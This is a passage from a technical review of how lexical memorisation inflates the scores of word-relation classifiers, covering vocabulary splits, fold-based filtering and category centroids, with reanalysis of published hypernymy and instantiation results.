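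Testing on mismatched pairs can overstate a classifier's errors, because some of them are true hypernym pairs. If the test set contains cat–animal and dog–pet, the procedure also produces cat–pet. Levy and colleagues assumed that all the mismatched pairs were false, so even a perfect classifier could have a match error above zero. The test can also be too easy, because most random mismatches join words from different topics. A classifier could reject rifle–animal just because the two words rarely share contexts, and still wrongly accept cat–dog. A low match error shows that a classifier is comparing the two words, but it may be comparing their topics rather than checking for hypernymy.

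### A baseline that tested the wrong word

A dataset can offer a shortcut even when a one-word baseline fails on it, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They added a code word to each sentence in a dataset of sentence pairs. Code word A in the first sentence meant one label if the second sentence had B, another if it had D and a third if it had F. They arranged the other combinations so that no code word favoured any label by itself. A model given only one of the sentences could therefore do no better than chance, while a model given both could use the code words to get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

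Unaltered data had a milder version of the problem. Their classifier reached 70.1% accuracy from the second sentence alone. Adding only the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, although that noun looks useless to a human reader. With the extra word, the classifier solved 15% of the examples that the one-sentence model had got wrong.

In *Instances and Concepts in Distributional Space*, Boleda, Gupta and Padó (2017) trained logistic regression classifiers to detect instantiation, the relation between a named entity and its category, as in *Mozart–composer*. They made three false pairs from each true one: the entity with a wrong category, the true pair reversed, and the entity with another entity. To test for memorisation, they trained a baseline on the first word alone. Its F1 was 0.32 when the only false pairs were those with wrong categories, and 0.01 when all three kinds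 were included. The classifier that used both words, concatenated, scored 0.79 in both cases. They concluded that the baseline's failure "excludes memorization as a significant factor in our setup".

The design of the data suggests that this conclusion was too strong, although this is an inference that Boleda and colleagues did not test. They did not reuse any entity from the true pairs across the training, validation and test sets, so a classifier could hardly have gained from memorising entities. However, they did not separate the categories this way. The dataset has 7,106 true pairs but only 540 categories, about 13 true pairs per category on average, so many categories must have recurred across the sets. A classifier could have memorised the categories in the second slot, and the baseline never received that slot.

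The baseline, which uses only the first word, would have failed in any case. Each true pair has a matching false pair with the same entity and a wrong category, so when these are the only false pairs, the entity doesn't help predict the label. When all the pairs are combined, an entity in first position belongs to a true pair only about a third of the time, and a category in first position never does. The best guess is therefore always "no", which gives an F1 of zero, close to the 0.01 that Boleda and colleagues found.

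A baseline that saw only the second word could have done much better by answering yes whenever that word was a category. On all the pairs together, it would accept every true pair and an equal number of pairs with wrong categories, for an F1 of 0.67. It would only need to tell categories from entities, without memorising any particular category.

The F1 of 0.79 on wrong categories alone is harder to explain without a clue in the second word. In that test, the true and false pairs have the same entities. If they also had the same categories equally often, any linear classifier would give both groups the same average score, which would make an F1 of 0.79 very hard to reach. Probably some categories occurred mostly in true pairs and others mostly in false ones. This would happen if, for example, Boleda and colleagues drew the wrong categories evenly from the list of 540, because a common category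 such as *city* would then have many more true pairs than false ones.

In their 2018 study, Gupta and the same two colleagues kept both entities and categories separate between the training and test sets, and they listed splits that prevent memorisation among the improvements over their earlier work. Logistic regression scored only 0.55 on pairs with random wrong categories. Without the filtering, the F1 of their best network rose by up to 0.18. These results make it more plausible that repeated categories had raised the 2017 scores, but they can't show by how much, because the 2018 dataset also has different true pairs and a new selection of false ones.

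## How filters remove the shared words

To find out what a classifier can do without memorised words, researchers have to test it on unseen words. This means controlling where each word goes, and every method of doing so costs data. The methods are easiest to compare on one small, invented dataset:

| Pair | Label |
|---|---|
| cat–animal | yes |
| dog–animal | yes |
| car–vehicle | yes |
| van–vehicle | yes |
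| sofa–furniture | yes |
| cat–furniture | no |
| car–animal | no |
| sofa–vehicle | no |

The eight pairs contain eight different words. Only *dog* and *van* occur just once.

### Splitting the vocabulary

Levy and colleagues first assigned each word at random to training or to test. A pair went into the training set if both its words were training words, and into the test set if both were test words. They discarded "mixed" pairs, which had one word of each kind.

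Suppose the draw assigns *cat*, *van*, *animal* and *furniture* to training and the other four words to testing. The training set is then cat–animal and cat–furniture, and the test set is car–vehicle and sofa–vehicle. The remaining four pairs each contain one training word and one test word, so they are discarded, which removes half the data.

A short calculation shows that this loss is typical. If each word has a probability q of becoming a test word, the expected shares of pairs are:

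- both words in training: (1 − q)²
- both words in test: q²
- mixed: 2q(1 − q)

At q = 0.5, half of the pairs are mixed, and Levy and colleagues did discard about half of each dataset. A smaller test vocabulary discards fewer pairs but quickly shrinks the test set. At q = 0.3, the split discards 42% of the pairs and leaves 49% for training and only 9% for testing.

These averages don't depend on how often each word occurs, but frequent words make any single split less predictable. In the small dataset, the draw for *animal* affects three pairs at once. Roller and Erk found that results could vary considerably when they redrew such a split with a new random seed, so a score from one fixed split is less certain than it looks.

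A separate vocabulary for the validation set raises the cost. Suppose that researchers want 70% of the surviving pairs for training, 25% for testing and 5% for validation. A pair survives only if both its words land in the same set, so each set's share of the pairs depends on the square of its share of the words. The word shares therefore have to be proportional to the square roots of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, which gives about 54%, 32% and 14% of the vocabulary. The expected share of pairs that survive is:

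0.54² + 0.32² + 0.14² ≈ 0.41

Shwartz and colleagues aimed for roughly these proportions and kept 28,295 of their 70,679 pairs, or 40%. In *Olive Oil is Made of Olives, Baby Oil is Made for Babies*, Shwartz and Waterson (2018) split a dataset of noun compounds, such as *olive oil*, in the same way. They kept 7,213 of 19,158, or 38%, which also matches what the formula predicts from the relative sizes of their three sets.

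Researchers can lose fewer pairs by choosing the word groups deliberately. *RankAlign* (2025), which tests a method for large language models on hypernymy, treats words as points in a graph and each pair as a line between two points. It then uses the Kernighan–Lin algorithm to find two groups of words with few lines between them. This split had 2,676 training pairs and 419 test pairs. Another split of the same data, which did not need to discard any pairs, had 4,018 in total, so the graph method apparently kept about 77%. Assigning words at random would keep about 59% on average for sets of the same relative sizes.

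This approach can change the balance of labels, because false pairs often join words from different topics, and a cut that follows topics can remove many of them. In the small dataset, the best useful cut puts *car*, *van* and *vehicle* in one group and the other five words in a second. It discards only car–animal and sofa–vehicle, but both are false pairs, so the remaining test set contains two pairs, both true and both about vehicles.

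### Holding out words in turn

A fixed split never uses the mixed pairs. Roller and colleagues avoided this by training a new classifier for each test word. On BLESS, they held out one of the 200 nouns with all its pairs, dropped any remaining pair containing a word that the held-out noun was paired with, and trained on the rest. They repeated this for every noun and averaged the accuracies. On the 2012 dataset by Baroni and colleagues, they did the same, holding out one narrower word at a time.

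On the small dataset, the procedure takes five rounds:

| Held-out word | Test pairs | Training pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| *cat* | cat–animal, cat–furniture | 3 of 6 |
| *dog* | dog–animal | 5 of 7 |
| *car* | car–vehicle, car–animal | 2 of 6 |
| *van* | van–vehicle | 5 of 7 |
| *sofa* | sofa–furniture, sofa–vehicle | 3 of 6 |

Every pair is a test pair exactly once. The filter removes pairs only from the training data, and the number it removes differs from round to round. When *car* is held out, the filter has to remove every other pair with *vehicle* or *animal*, which leaves only the two pairs with *furniture* for training.

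The filter also has to remove training pairs in which the held-out word comes second. BLESS pairs nouns with other members of their class, so *dog* can be the first word in some pairs and the second word in others, such as cat–dog. If the filter checked only the first word, cat–dog could stay in training while *dog* was being tested.

Training one classifier per word takes a lot of computing, with 1,376 rounds for the 1,376 narrower words in the 2012 dataset. Roller and Erk reduced the number of rounds by dividing the first words into 20 groups, or folds. In each round, the test set contains all pairs whose first word is in one fold, and the training set contains pairs that share no word with them in either slot. If *car* is in the test fold and the data include car–vehicle and car–truck, the training set excludes every pair with *car*, *vehicle* or *truck*.

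With the folds {*cat*, *dog*}, {*car*, *van*} and {*sofa*}, the small dataset needs three rounds instead of five, with training sets of three, two and three pairs. Roller and Erk noted that the size of their training sets varied "dramatically", although their test sets were about the same size. A low score in one round may therefore be due to a shortage of training data rather than especially difficult test words.

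The filter can also remove the training examples that would be most useful for the test. Weeds and colleagues gave the example of *robin* in BLESS. The training data lose both *robin* and the words it is related to in the test set, so little may be left about birds. When they began filtering BLESS, they switched from five folds to ten to keep enough training data. With ten folds, each test set is half as large, so the filter removes fewer words from the training data.

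### Many small test folds

Gupta and colleagues went much further with small test sets in their counter-memorisation filtering. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing, as usual, but divided them into 83 equal folds. For each fold, they removed from the training and validation data every pair that shared a word with the fold. If the fold contained *George Washington–president of the United States*, for example, they removed *George Washington–general* and any pair with *president of the United States*.

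As a procedure, the method looks like this:

```
divide the pairs at random into TRAIN (80%), VALID (10%), TEST (10%)
divide TEST into k folds of equal size

for each fold F:
    W       = all words in F, from both slots
    train_F = the pairs in TRAIN that contain no word in W
    valid_F = the pairs in VALID that contain no word in W
    fit a classifier on train_F, using valid_F to choose settings
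    score_F = F1 of this classifier on F

report the average of score_F over the k folds
```

Suppose the random division of the small dataset puts cat–animal and sofa–vehicle in the test set, and there is no validation set. If the two pairs form a single fold, W contains *cat*, *animal*, *sofa* and *vehicle*. Each of the six training pairs contains at least one of these words, so the filter removes them all and leaves nothing to train on. With two folds of one pair each, the classifier can train on car–vehicle, van–vehicle and sofa–furniture for the cat–animal test, and on dog–animal, cat–furniture and car–animal for the sofa–vehicle test.

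Gupta and colleagues chose 83 folds so that the filtered training sets would keep 90% of the original training data on average. A balanced version of their dataset has 10,938 pairs, so each fold would contain about 132. Testing one pair at a time would have kept more training data, but they rejected it because it would have taken too much computation.

The size of the folds matters so much because some category words are very frequent. Suppose that one category is the second word in a share f of all pairs, and that a fold contains m pairs drawn at random. The fold will contain the category with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ, and the filter will then remove a share f of the training data because of it. The average loss from this one category is:

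average loss = f · (1 − (1 − f)ᵐ)

If a category appears in 10% of the pairs, the filter removes on average 1% of the training data for that category when each fold has one pair, and about 7.5% when each fold has 13. If the whole test set is one fold of about 1,000 pairs, it almost certainly contains the category, so the filter removes the full 10%. The same happens with every other common category, so filtering against a single large test set can remove most of the training data.

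A rough calculation suggests that frequent categories caused most of the loss in the instantiation data too. If all 577 categories were equally common, filtering out 13 of them would remove little more than 2% of the training pairs. Filtering out the entities would add only a fraction of a percentage point, because each occurs in very few pairs. Gupta and colleagues lost 10% on average, which implies that some categories are much more common than others. The loss also varies between folds, because filtering for a fold with *Mumbai–city* removes every training pair with *city*, while filtering for a fold of rare categories removes almost nothing.

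Gupta and colleagues calculated F1 for each fold and averaged the results. With small folds, this average can differ from a single F1 for all test pairs together. Suppose two folds have two true pairs each. In one, the classifier finds both and makes no mistakes, for an F1 of 1. In the other, it finds neither and wrongly accepts one false pair, for an F1 of 0. The average is 0.50, while the F1 for the two folds together is 0.57. Filtered and unfiltered scores are fully comparable only if researchers average them in the same way.

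### Datasets in which no word repeats

Researchers can also avoid the need for a filter by preventing repetition when they build the dataset, as Weeds and colleagues did for their WordNet data. They began with 7,613 nouns that were not rare and had one sense that accounted for more than half of the noun's uses in a labelled corpus. They then added a hypernym pair from these nouns only if neither word had already appeared in the same position in another pair. They included a third of the accepted hypernym pairs in reverse order as false pairs, along with the same number of pairs from the same class. The resulting balanced dataset had 2,564 pairs.

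Applying the rule to the small dataset from top to bottom keeps three pairs: cat–animal, car–vehicle and sofa–furniture. It removes dog–animal because *animal* has already been used, and it removes all the other pairs too. The three that remain are all true, so the builder would need new words to make false ones.

The number of pairs cannot exceed the number of different words in either slot. BLESS would shrink from 14,547 pairs to at most 200, which is why Weeds and colleagues used WordNet instead. The 5,469 true pairs in the instantiation data would shrink to at most 577, one for each category. The method therefore suits relations for which a large dictionary can supply new words, but not those in which many members share a few categories.

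The rule also allows a word to appear once in each slot. *Mammal* could be the second word of cat–mammal and the first word of mammal–animal, and a random split could put one pair in training and the other in the test set. With difference vectors, what a linear classifier learns about *mammal* in one slot affects how it scores the word in the other, although this is not lexical memorisation in the strict sense. The overlap seems to have been harmless, since classifiers with random vectors scored no more than 52% on these data.

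### Filtering only one slot

A split that keeps only one slot's words separate discards no pairs, because each pair has exactly one word in that slot and so can't be mixed. If *vehicle* is the only second word in the test set of the small dataset, the test set has three pairs and the training set has the other five. However, *car* and *sofa* occur in both sets, so the classifier can still use what it has memorised about them.

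The noun compounds show the size of this gap. Shwartz and Waterson classified how the two nouns in a compound are related, using 37 relations in the more detailed version of the data. A classifier can memorise that compounds ending in *guide*, such as *travel guide* and *fishing guide*, usually have the relation "topic". The researchers compared a full lexical split with splits that separated only the first nouns or only the last nouns. Both partial splits kept all 19,158 compounds.

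They also tested a lookup table that gives each compound the most common relation for one of its nouns. These are its F1 scores:

| Nouns kept separate | Compounds kept | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 19,158 | 0.319 |
| Last nouns only | 19,158 | 0.222 |
| First nouns only | 19,158 | 0.292 |
| Both | 7,213 | 0.066 |

When neither noun appeared in the training set, the lookup table's answer is a guess. When only one is new, the table can use the other and keeps most of its original score. If the training and test sets share last nouns but not first nouns, the score hardly changes, because the last nouns were the better clue.

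A partial filter can still be useful if it covers the slot whose words reveal the most about the label. The hypernymy data in *RankAlign* have only 44 broader words, so a classifier could easily memorise all of them. One split reserves ten of these words, including *vehicle* and *jewelry*, for the test set, after a check that they overlap little in meaning with the others. Narrower words can still appear in both training and test sets. Boleda and colleagues did the reverse in 2017, separating only the entities.

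Filtering only the categories can leave a usable shortcut in the entity slot, depending on the false pairs. This happens, for example, if some entities occur mainly in true pairs.

### Keeping the validation set separate

Levy and colleagues took their validation set from the training vocabulary, so the two sets shared words. This let no test words into training, but Shwartz and colleagues noticed that tuning on shared words selects settings that help the classifier to memorise. These settings include how strongly to penalise large weights.

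Suppose a weak penalty gives an F1 of 0.90 on validation pairs with familiar words, and a strong penalty gives 0.80. The researchers choose the weak penalty. But on unseen words, the weak penalty might give 0.60 and the strong one 0.70, so they have chosen the worse classifier for the test they care about.

Words shared between the training and test sets inflate the final score, but words shared between the training and validation sets tend to lower it, because the settings chosen on that validation set are wrong for unseen words. This may partly explain some of the low scores that Levy and colleagues reported under a lexical split, although they did not measure the effect.

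Later papers differed in which sets could share words. *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (2018) follows Shwartz and colleagues in giving the training, validation and test sets separate vocabularies. *Concurrent Learning of Semantic Relations* (2018) keeps only the test set's vocabulary separate, so the training and validation sets can share words.

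Gupta and colleagues wrote that their method ensures zero overlap among all three sets, but the step they describe only removes pairs that share a word with the test fold. Unless they also compared the training and validation sets, those two sets could share words, and the tuning of their neural networks could have favoured memorisation. Also removing from train_F every pair that contains a word in valid_F would prevent this.

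That extra line can remove a lot of training data. Roller and Erk used one fold for testing, the previous fold for validation and the other 18 for training. They removed validation pairs that overlapped with the test fold, and training pairs that overlapped with either. In the small dataset, which has three folds, suppose {*sofa*} is the test fold and {*car*, *van*} the validation fold. The test pairs contain *vehicle* and *furniture*, so car–animal is the only validation pair left. The training fold then loses cat–furniture because it shares *furniture* with the test set, and cat–animal and dog–animal because they share *animal* with the validation set, which leaves no training pairs.

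### What counts as the same word

These filters all need a rule for deciding when two words are the same. The simplest rule compares spellings, but removing *body* from training achieves very little if *bodies* stays, because the two forms have similar meanings and usually similar embeddings. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits its data by lemma, the dictionary form of a word. If the training set contains the pair *body–leg*, no test pair can contain *body*, *bodies*, *leg* or *legs*.

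The choice matters especially for language models, which produce a new representation each time a word occurs. Cao and colleagues had 6,123 hypernym pairs when they counted lemmas, but 769,979 when they counted every combination of occurrences in text, about 126 per lemma pair. A random split of the occurrences would put almost every lemma pair in both the training and test sets, even though no two items were identical.

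Capital letters cause a smaller version of the same problem. In *3D-EX*, Almeman, Sheikhi and Espinosa-Anke (2023) combined entries from ten dictionaries and other sources. They converted all text to lower case before making a lexical split, which kept all the entries for a term in one set. The split applies only to the term that an entry defines, so words in the definitions can still appear in more than one set.

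Names of more than one word are harder to filter. WordNet groups *Washington*, *George Washington* and *President Washington* as names for the same person, and the embeddings that Gupta and colleagues used had separate entries for the first two. If both had been in the dataset, a filter that compared spellings could have left *Washington–general* in training while testing *George Washington–general*. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by using only one name from each group. They chose the longest name that had an embedding, mainly because it was the least ambiguous. Using one name per group also keeps other WordNet synonyms from appearing in both the training and test sets.

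The opposite problem occurs when two entities share a name. The dataset includes William Gilbert the poet and William Gilbert the physicist. A filter that compares names treats them as one word, which is correct here because the classifier receives the same embedding for both. If the filter treated them as different people, the test set could contain an embedding that had already appeared with a label in the training set.

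Matching whole names still leaves partial overlaps. *Gulf* and *Gulf of Patras* have different embeddings, so a filter can remove one and keep the other. A stricter filter could remove any name that shares a part with a test name, but if *George Washington* were in the test set, it would also remove *George Eliot* and *Washington Irving*. Such a filter would remove many names for little benefit, since a shared first name is almost no help in predicting a person's category.

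Even a careful word-matching rule leaves similar words in training, such as *lorry* when the test word is *van*. *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* therefore adds a split by topic for datasets such as BLESS, whose pairs belong to separate domains. Each domain serves as the test set in turn, with another domain for validation. Holding out a domain does not remove all shared words. *Alligator* and *horse* belong to different domains in BLESS, but *animal* is a broader term for both, so a classifier could still memorise *animal* unless a word filter removes it.

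## Filtering tested on entities and their categories

Instantiation data give a classifier ample opportunity to memorise, because a few category words are paired with many names. Gupta and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary embeddings contain enough information to detect this relation, and they filtered out shared words as a precaution. They also ran their main network without the filter on six versions of the data, so their results directly show the effect of repeated words.

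### True pairs and four kinds of false pair

Gupta and colleagues took the true pairs from WordNet, which links entities to their categories separately from hypernymy. They kept only the pairs in which both words had an embedding in the Google News collection, about 1.4 million embeddings that Mikolov and colleagues had trained on 100 billion words of news. This left 5,469 true pairs, with 4,750 entities and 577 categories. Gupta and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed during training because they wanted to study a general-purpose space, not one tuned to their task.

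WordNet also sorts nouns into broad classes. People account for 2,742 of the true pairs, locations for 1,746 and objects such as rivers for 633. The remaining 348 cover artifacts, written works, events and a few others.

Gupta and colleagues altered each true pair in four ways to make confounders:

| Confounder | Change to the true pair | Example from *Mumbai–city* |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Swap the two words | *city–Mumbai* |
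| Inst2Inst | Replace the category with another entity of the same broad class | *Mumbai–Vicksburg* |
| NotInst-global | Replace the category with a wrong one from the whole dataset | *Mumbai–statesman* |
| NotInst-inClass | Replace the category with a wrong one from the same broad class | *Mumbai–residential area* |

Combining the true pairs with one kind of confounder makes a balanced dataset. Two other datasets combine the true pairs with three kinds of confounder, so only a quarter of their pairs are true. Union-global contains the Inverse, Inst2Inst and NotInst-global confounders, and Union-inClass has NotInst-inClass in place of NotInst-global.

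A classifier can reject every Inverse and Inst2Inst pair without comparing the two words, just by checking whether the first is an entity and the second a category. In their 2017 pilot study, Boleda and colleagues found that a baseline given only the first word reached an F1 of 0.96 on inverted pairs, and a rule based on capital letters reached 1.00. Their classifiers scored only 0.75 to 0.78 on inverted hypernym pairs, which are harder because both words are common nouns.

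Reversal remains a useful test for hypernymy. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses a version of it on the language models Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, swapping the two words and inverting the expected label. Accuracy on hypernymy fell by 0.07 to 0.09.

The two NotInst sets differ because their false pairs also have an entity first and a category second. To reject *Mumbai–statesman*, a classifier has to detect that the category doesn't fit the entity.

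### Scores on unseen words

Gupta and colleagues chose the number of units in each hidden layer separately for each network, from 5 to 800. With the filter in place and the embeddings concatenated, the F1 scores were:

| False pairs | Yes to every pair | Logistic regression | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Inst2Inst | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
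| NotInst-global | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| NotInst-inClass | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Union-global | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Union-inClass | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Logistic regression does as well as the networks when it only has to tell entities from categories. On both NotInst sets, where it has to judge whether the two words match, it scores below the always-positive baseline. Gupta and colleagues write that it also fails to beat the baseline on the Union sets, but they report 0.55 for logistic regression and 0.40 for the baseline.

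The always-positive baseline of 0.40 is very weak for the Union sets. A classifier that only tells entities from categories would score 0.67, as on the combined data from 2017. On Union-inClass, the two networks beat the baseline by 17 and 23 points but still score below 0.67.

Such a classifier also helps to explain why the Union scores are lower than those on the separate sets. It would score 1.00 on Inverse and Inst2Inst and 0.67 on NotInst-inClass, an average of 0.89, but the same decisions would score 0.67 on Union-inClass. Some of the drop therefore comes from adding more false pairs to the same number of true ones. Gupta and colleagues took the lower Union scores as a sign that different confounders need different transformations of the input, which may also be true.

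Now suppose that the classifier also checks whether the entity and the category belong to the same broad class. On NotInst-inClass this doesn't help, and the score stays at 0.67. On NotInst-global it helps a lot. People make up 50% of the true pairs, locations 32% and objects 12%, so if the wrong categories follow the same distribution, the share that lands in the right class by chance is about:

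0.50² + 0.32² + 0.12² + … ≈ 0.37

For every 100 true pairs, the classifier would then wrongly accept 37 false ones, which gives an F1 of 200 / 237, or 0.84.

The networks' filtered scores are very close to these figures: 0.85 and 0.82 on NotInst-global, and 0.70 and 0.69 on NotInst-inClass. On unseen words, the networks may be doing little more than matching people with categories of people and places with categories of places. The scores don't prove this, since other mixtures of errors could produce the same F1. But the broad classes are prominent in the embeddings. When Gupta and colleagues automatically sorted the embeddings into a few clusters, the main division separated people from places and objects.

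The two-layer network's errors are consistent with this. It accepted the writer Edna Ferber as a composer, and the Cheshire Cat as a writer as well as a fictional character. Gupta and colleagues traced most errors to this kind of semantic relatedness. They traced others to ambiguous names, such as *Albert Smith*, which several politicians, cricketers and footballers share. They also traced some to changes over time. The network did not accept *Stagira* as a city, presumably because modern news mentions the ancient city only as a ruin.

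A few of the apparent errors were correct answers. The network labelled Richard Brinsley Sheridan a politician, which he was, but WordNet lists him only as a playwright. Such gaps in WordNet should matter most for NotInst-inClass, because a random category from the right class is more likely to be true by chance.

Subtracting the embeddings instead of concatenating them made little difference on most sets, but it raised the two-layer network's score from 0.69 to 0.72 on NotInst-inClass and from 0.63 to 0.67 on Union-inClass. Gupta and colleagues suggest it helped because subtraction pairs up the corresponding numbers in the two embeddings.

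### The same network without the filter

The comparison with and without filtering covers the two-layer network with concatenated embeddings. The last two columns give the margin over answering yes to every pair:

| False pairs | Filtered F1 | Unfiltered F1 | Fall | Filtered margin | Unfiltered margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Inst2Inst | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
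| NotInst-global | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| NotInst-inClass | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Union-global | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Union-inClass | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

Filtering lowers the network's score very little on Inverse. The difference between entities and categories is general, so the network can learn it from hundreds of other words and apply it to new ones. Each pair also contains two clues, because both slots hold the wrong type of word when the pair is false.

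Inst2Inst needs only the same distinction, but filtering lowers its score by 0.08. The first word is always an entity, so the network only has to decide whether the second is an entity or a category. Some category words resemble names. Gupta and colleagues point out that the embedding of *gulf* may be biased by its use in names such as *Gulf of Patras*. A network trained on pairs containing *gulf* can still learn that it is a category, but one that hasn't seen the word in training may classify it as an entity. Filtering widens the gap from a perfect score from 0.01 to 0.09, a larger proportional change than on any other set.

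On the NotInst sets, the network can also use associations it learned for familiar words in training, such as which names go with *scientist*. The filter removes this help, so the network must rely on what it learned from other entities and categories. If it has learned that people go with categories of people, it can reject *Mendel–river*, but that doesn't help it reject *Mendel–lawyer*. This would explain why the score falls further on NotInst-inClass than on NotInst-global, and furthest on Union-inClass, which includes the same difficult pairs. Some of the fall may have other causes, such as the smaller training sets.

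Memorising single words probably explains only part of the unfiltered scores on the NotInst sets. In NotInst-global especially, neither word alone predicts the label well, so associations are a likelier source of the extra 0.08. Logistic regression without the filter would have been a good check, because it can memorise single words but can't learn associations. Gupta and colleagues published the comparison of filtered and unfiltered scores only for the two-layer network.

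The most worrying result in the table is on NotInst-inClass, where filtering cuts the network's margin over a classifier that ignores its input from 16 points to 2. Without filtering, the network appears to recognise instantiation fairly well even among similar categories.

However, F1 understates how much better the filtered classifier does than one that always answers yes. If precision and recall are both 0.69 on balanced data, the classifier gets 69% of the pairs right, while always answering yes gets 50%. Gupta and colleagues report only F1, and a score of 0.69 could mean an accuracy anywhere from about 55% to about 76%. Accuracy is lowest if the network finds every true pair but accepts most false ones, and highest if it accepts no false pairs but misses many true ones. The unfiltered score of 0.83 implies an accuracy of about 80% to 85%. Filtering therefore lowered accuracy, but the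 drop could be quite small or very large.

### Categories as averages of their members

Unseen categories may be so difficult partly because the embeddings of entities in the same category are, on average, more similar to each other than to the embedding of the category noun. Gupta and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.22 between two entities of the same category, such as *Madame Curie* and *Einstein*, but only 0.16 between an entity and the noun for its category. In a two-dimensional plot of patriarchs and geneticists, each category noun lies closer to the other category's members than to its own.

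They therefore tried representing a category by its centroid, the average of its members' embeddings. The centroid for *scientist* is the average for Curie, Einstein, Mendel and the others, and the embedding of the word *scientist* plays no part in it. Since an average of one or two names would mean little, they kept only the 159 categories with at least five entities. They then trained the networks again with both representations, using the filter each time:

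| False pairs | One layer, noun | One layer, centroid | Two layers, noun | Two layers, centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Inst2Inst | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| NotInst-global | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| NotInst-inClass | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Union-global | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Union-inClass | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The largest gain is on Union-inClass, where the one-layer network rises from 0.51 to 0.76. Much of that gain is due to the network's poor score with nouns. The two-layer network rises only from 0.65 to 0.67. Gupta and colleagues report a gain of 11 points by comparing the best network for each representation, 0.65 against 0.76.

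The evidence is more consistent on NotInst-inClass, where centroids raise both networks' scores by 8 points, to 0.79 and 0.75. Both scores are well above the 0.67 that a classifier could get by matching broad classes, and they are the best signs in the study that a network can match an entity with its particular category under filtering.

Centroids don't help classifiers tell entities from categories, and the two-layer network does slightly worse with them. This makes sense, because an average of names is likely to resemble a name. Gupta and colleagues also caution that where centroids do help, the reason may be a difference between proper and common nouns rather than anything about categories. All their entity embeddings come from names, so using a centroid means comparing names with names.

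### Where the averages come from

Gupta and colleagues believe that centroids are as safe from memorisation as noun embeddings. They computed each centroid only from entities in the training set, so, they say, no test entity contributed to any centroid. They add that a category's centroid, like its noun embedding, stays the same in every fold.

The two statements seem incompatible if the filter works as Gupta and colleagues describe. When *Mumbai–city* is in the test fold, the filtered training data contain no entities from which to compute a centroid for *city*. They do not explain how they handled this. Most plausibly, they computed the centroids once, from the training set before filtering, which would also explain why the centroids don't change between folds.

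If so, the classifier still can't have memorised a label for *city*, because its filtered training data contain no pair with that category. But the centroid gives it information from labelled pairs that the filter was supposed to remove. The centroid summarises which training entities are cities, so the classifier can accept *Mumbai* if it resembles them. A classifier that receives the noun embedding gets no known members of the test category, so the comparison is uneven, and some of the gain may come simply from having examples. Classifying new members from a few known ones is a reasonable and often realistic task, but it is easier than judging a category with no labelled examples.

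Centroids computed before filtering would also weaken the guarantee about test entities. *George Washington* belongs to two categories, so *George Washington–president of the United States* could be in the test set while *George Washington–general* is in training, and his embedding would then be part of the centroid for *general*. This is probably a minor problem, because the full dataset has only 719 more true pairs than entities, so at most 15% of entities have a second category. A true test pair is also never in the training set, so its entity cannot have contributed to the centroid it is tested against.

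In training, by contrast, the entity in a true pair normally has contributed to the centroid. This makes true training pairs look more similar than true test pairs. Suppose that a category has n entities with embeddings of length 1, and that any two of them have a cosine similarity of s. The similarity between an entity and the centroid is then:

- with the entity included in the average: √((1 + (n − 1)s) / n)
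- with the entity left out: s · √((n − 1) / (1 + (n − 2)s))

With s at the measured 0.22 and n at 10, close to the average number of entities per category, the first formula gives 0.55 and the second 0.40. Gupta and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.55 between entities and their centroids, and they note that a high value is expected because of how centroids are made. A network that learned to accept pairs with a similarity of around 0.55 might reject true test pairs at around 0.40. This would lower the centroid scores, counteracting the advantage of having known examples. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

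Leaving each entity out of its own category's average would remove the mismatch. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes such a procedure for 962 concepts in 23 categories. For each concept, the researchers recomputed its category's average from the remaining members, then assigned the concept to the category with the nearest average. Researchers could also make the comparison with nouns fair by giving the noun-based classifier the same known members as additional input.

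Gupta, Boleda and Padó returned to the idea with Matthijs Westera in *Distributional models of category concepts based on names of category members* (2021). They compared averages of name embeddings with noun embeddings on two tasks, predicting category membership and modelling human judgments of how related two categories are. The averages did better on both, particularly for categories with ambiguous nouns. The relatedness task compares whole categories and does not predict any entity's membership, so the averages' advantage there cannot come from a tested entity having been included in its own category's average.

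## Results on other word relations, and which models held up

Filtering lowered the F1 of Gupta and colleagues' network on instantiation by up to 0.18. Scores fell by similar amounts in studies of hypernymy and other relations, and in some studies filtering also changed which method scored best.

### A reversal on BLESS

In Roller and colleagues' four-way BLESS test, labelling every pair as random would be right 46% of the time. Excluding test words from training lowered the concatenation classifier's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.76 and the difference classifier's from 0.90 to 0.84. The difference classifier, which had scored lower before the exclusion, was therefore more accurate on new words.

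It would be easy to conclude that difference vectors resist memorisation, but the two classifiers also differed in other ways. The concatenation classifier was an SVM with a cubic kernel, which is flexible enough to store many combinations of words. The difference classifier was a logistic regression, and its input included the square of each difference as well as the difference itself. If u and v are the two embeddings and gᵢ are the weights on the squares, the squares contribute:

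Σ gᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ)² = Σ gᵢuᵢ² + Σ gᵢvᵢ² − 2 Σ gᵢuᵢvᵢ

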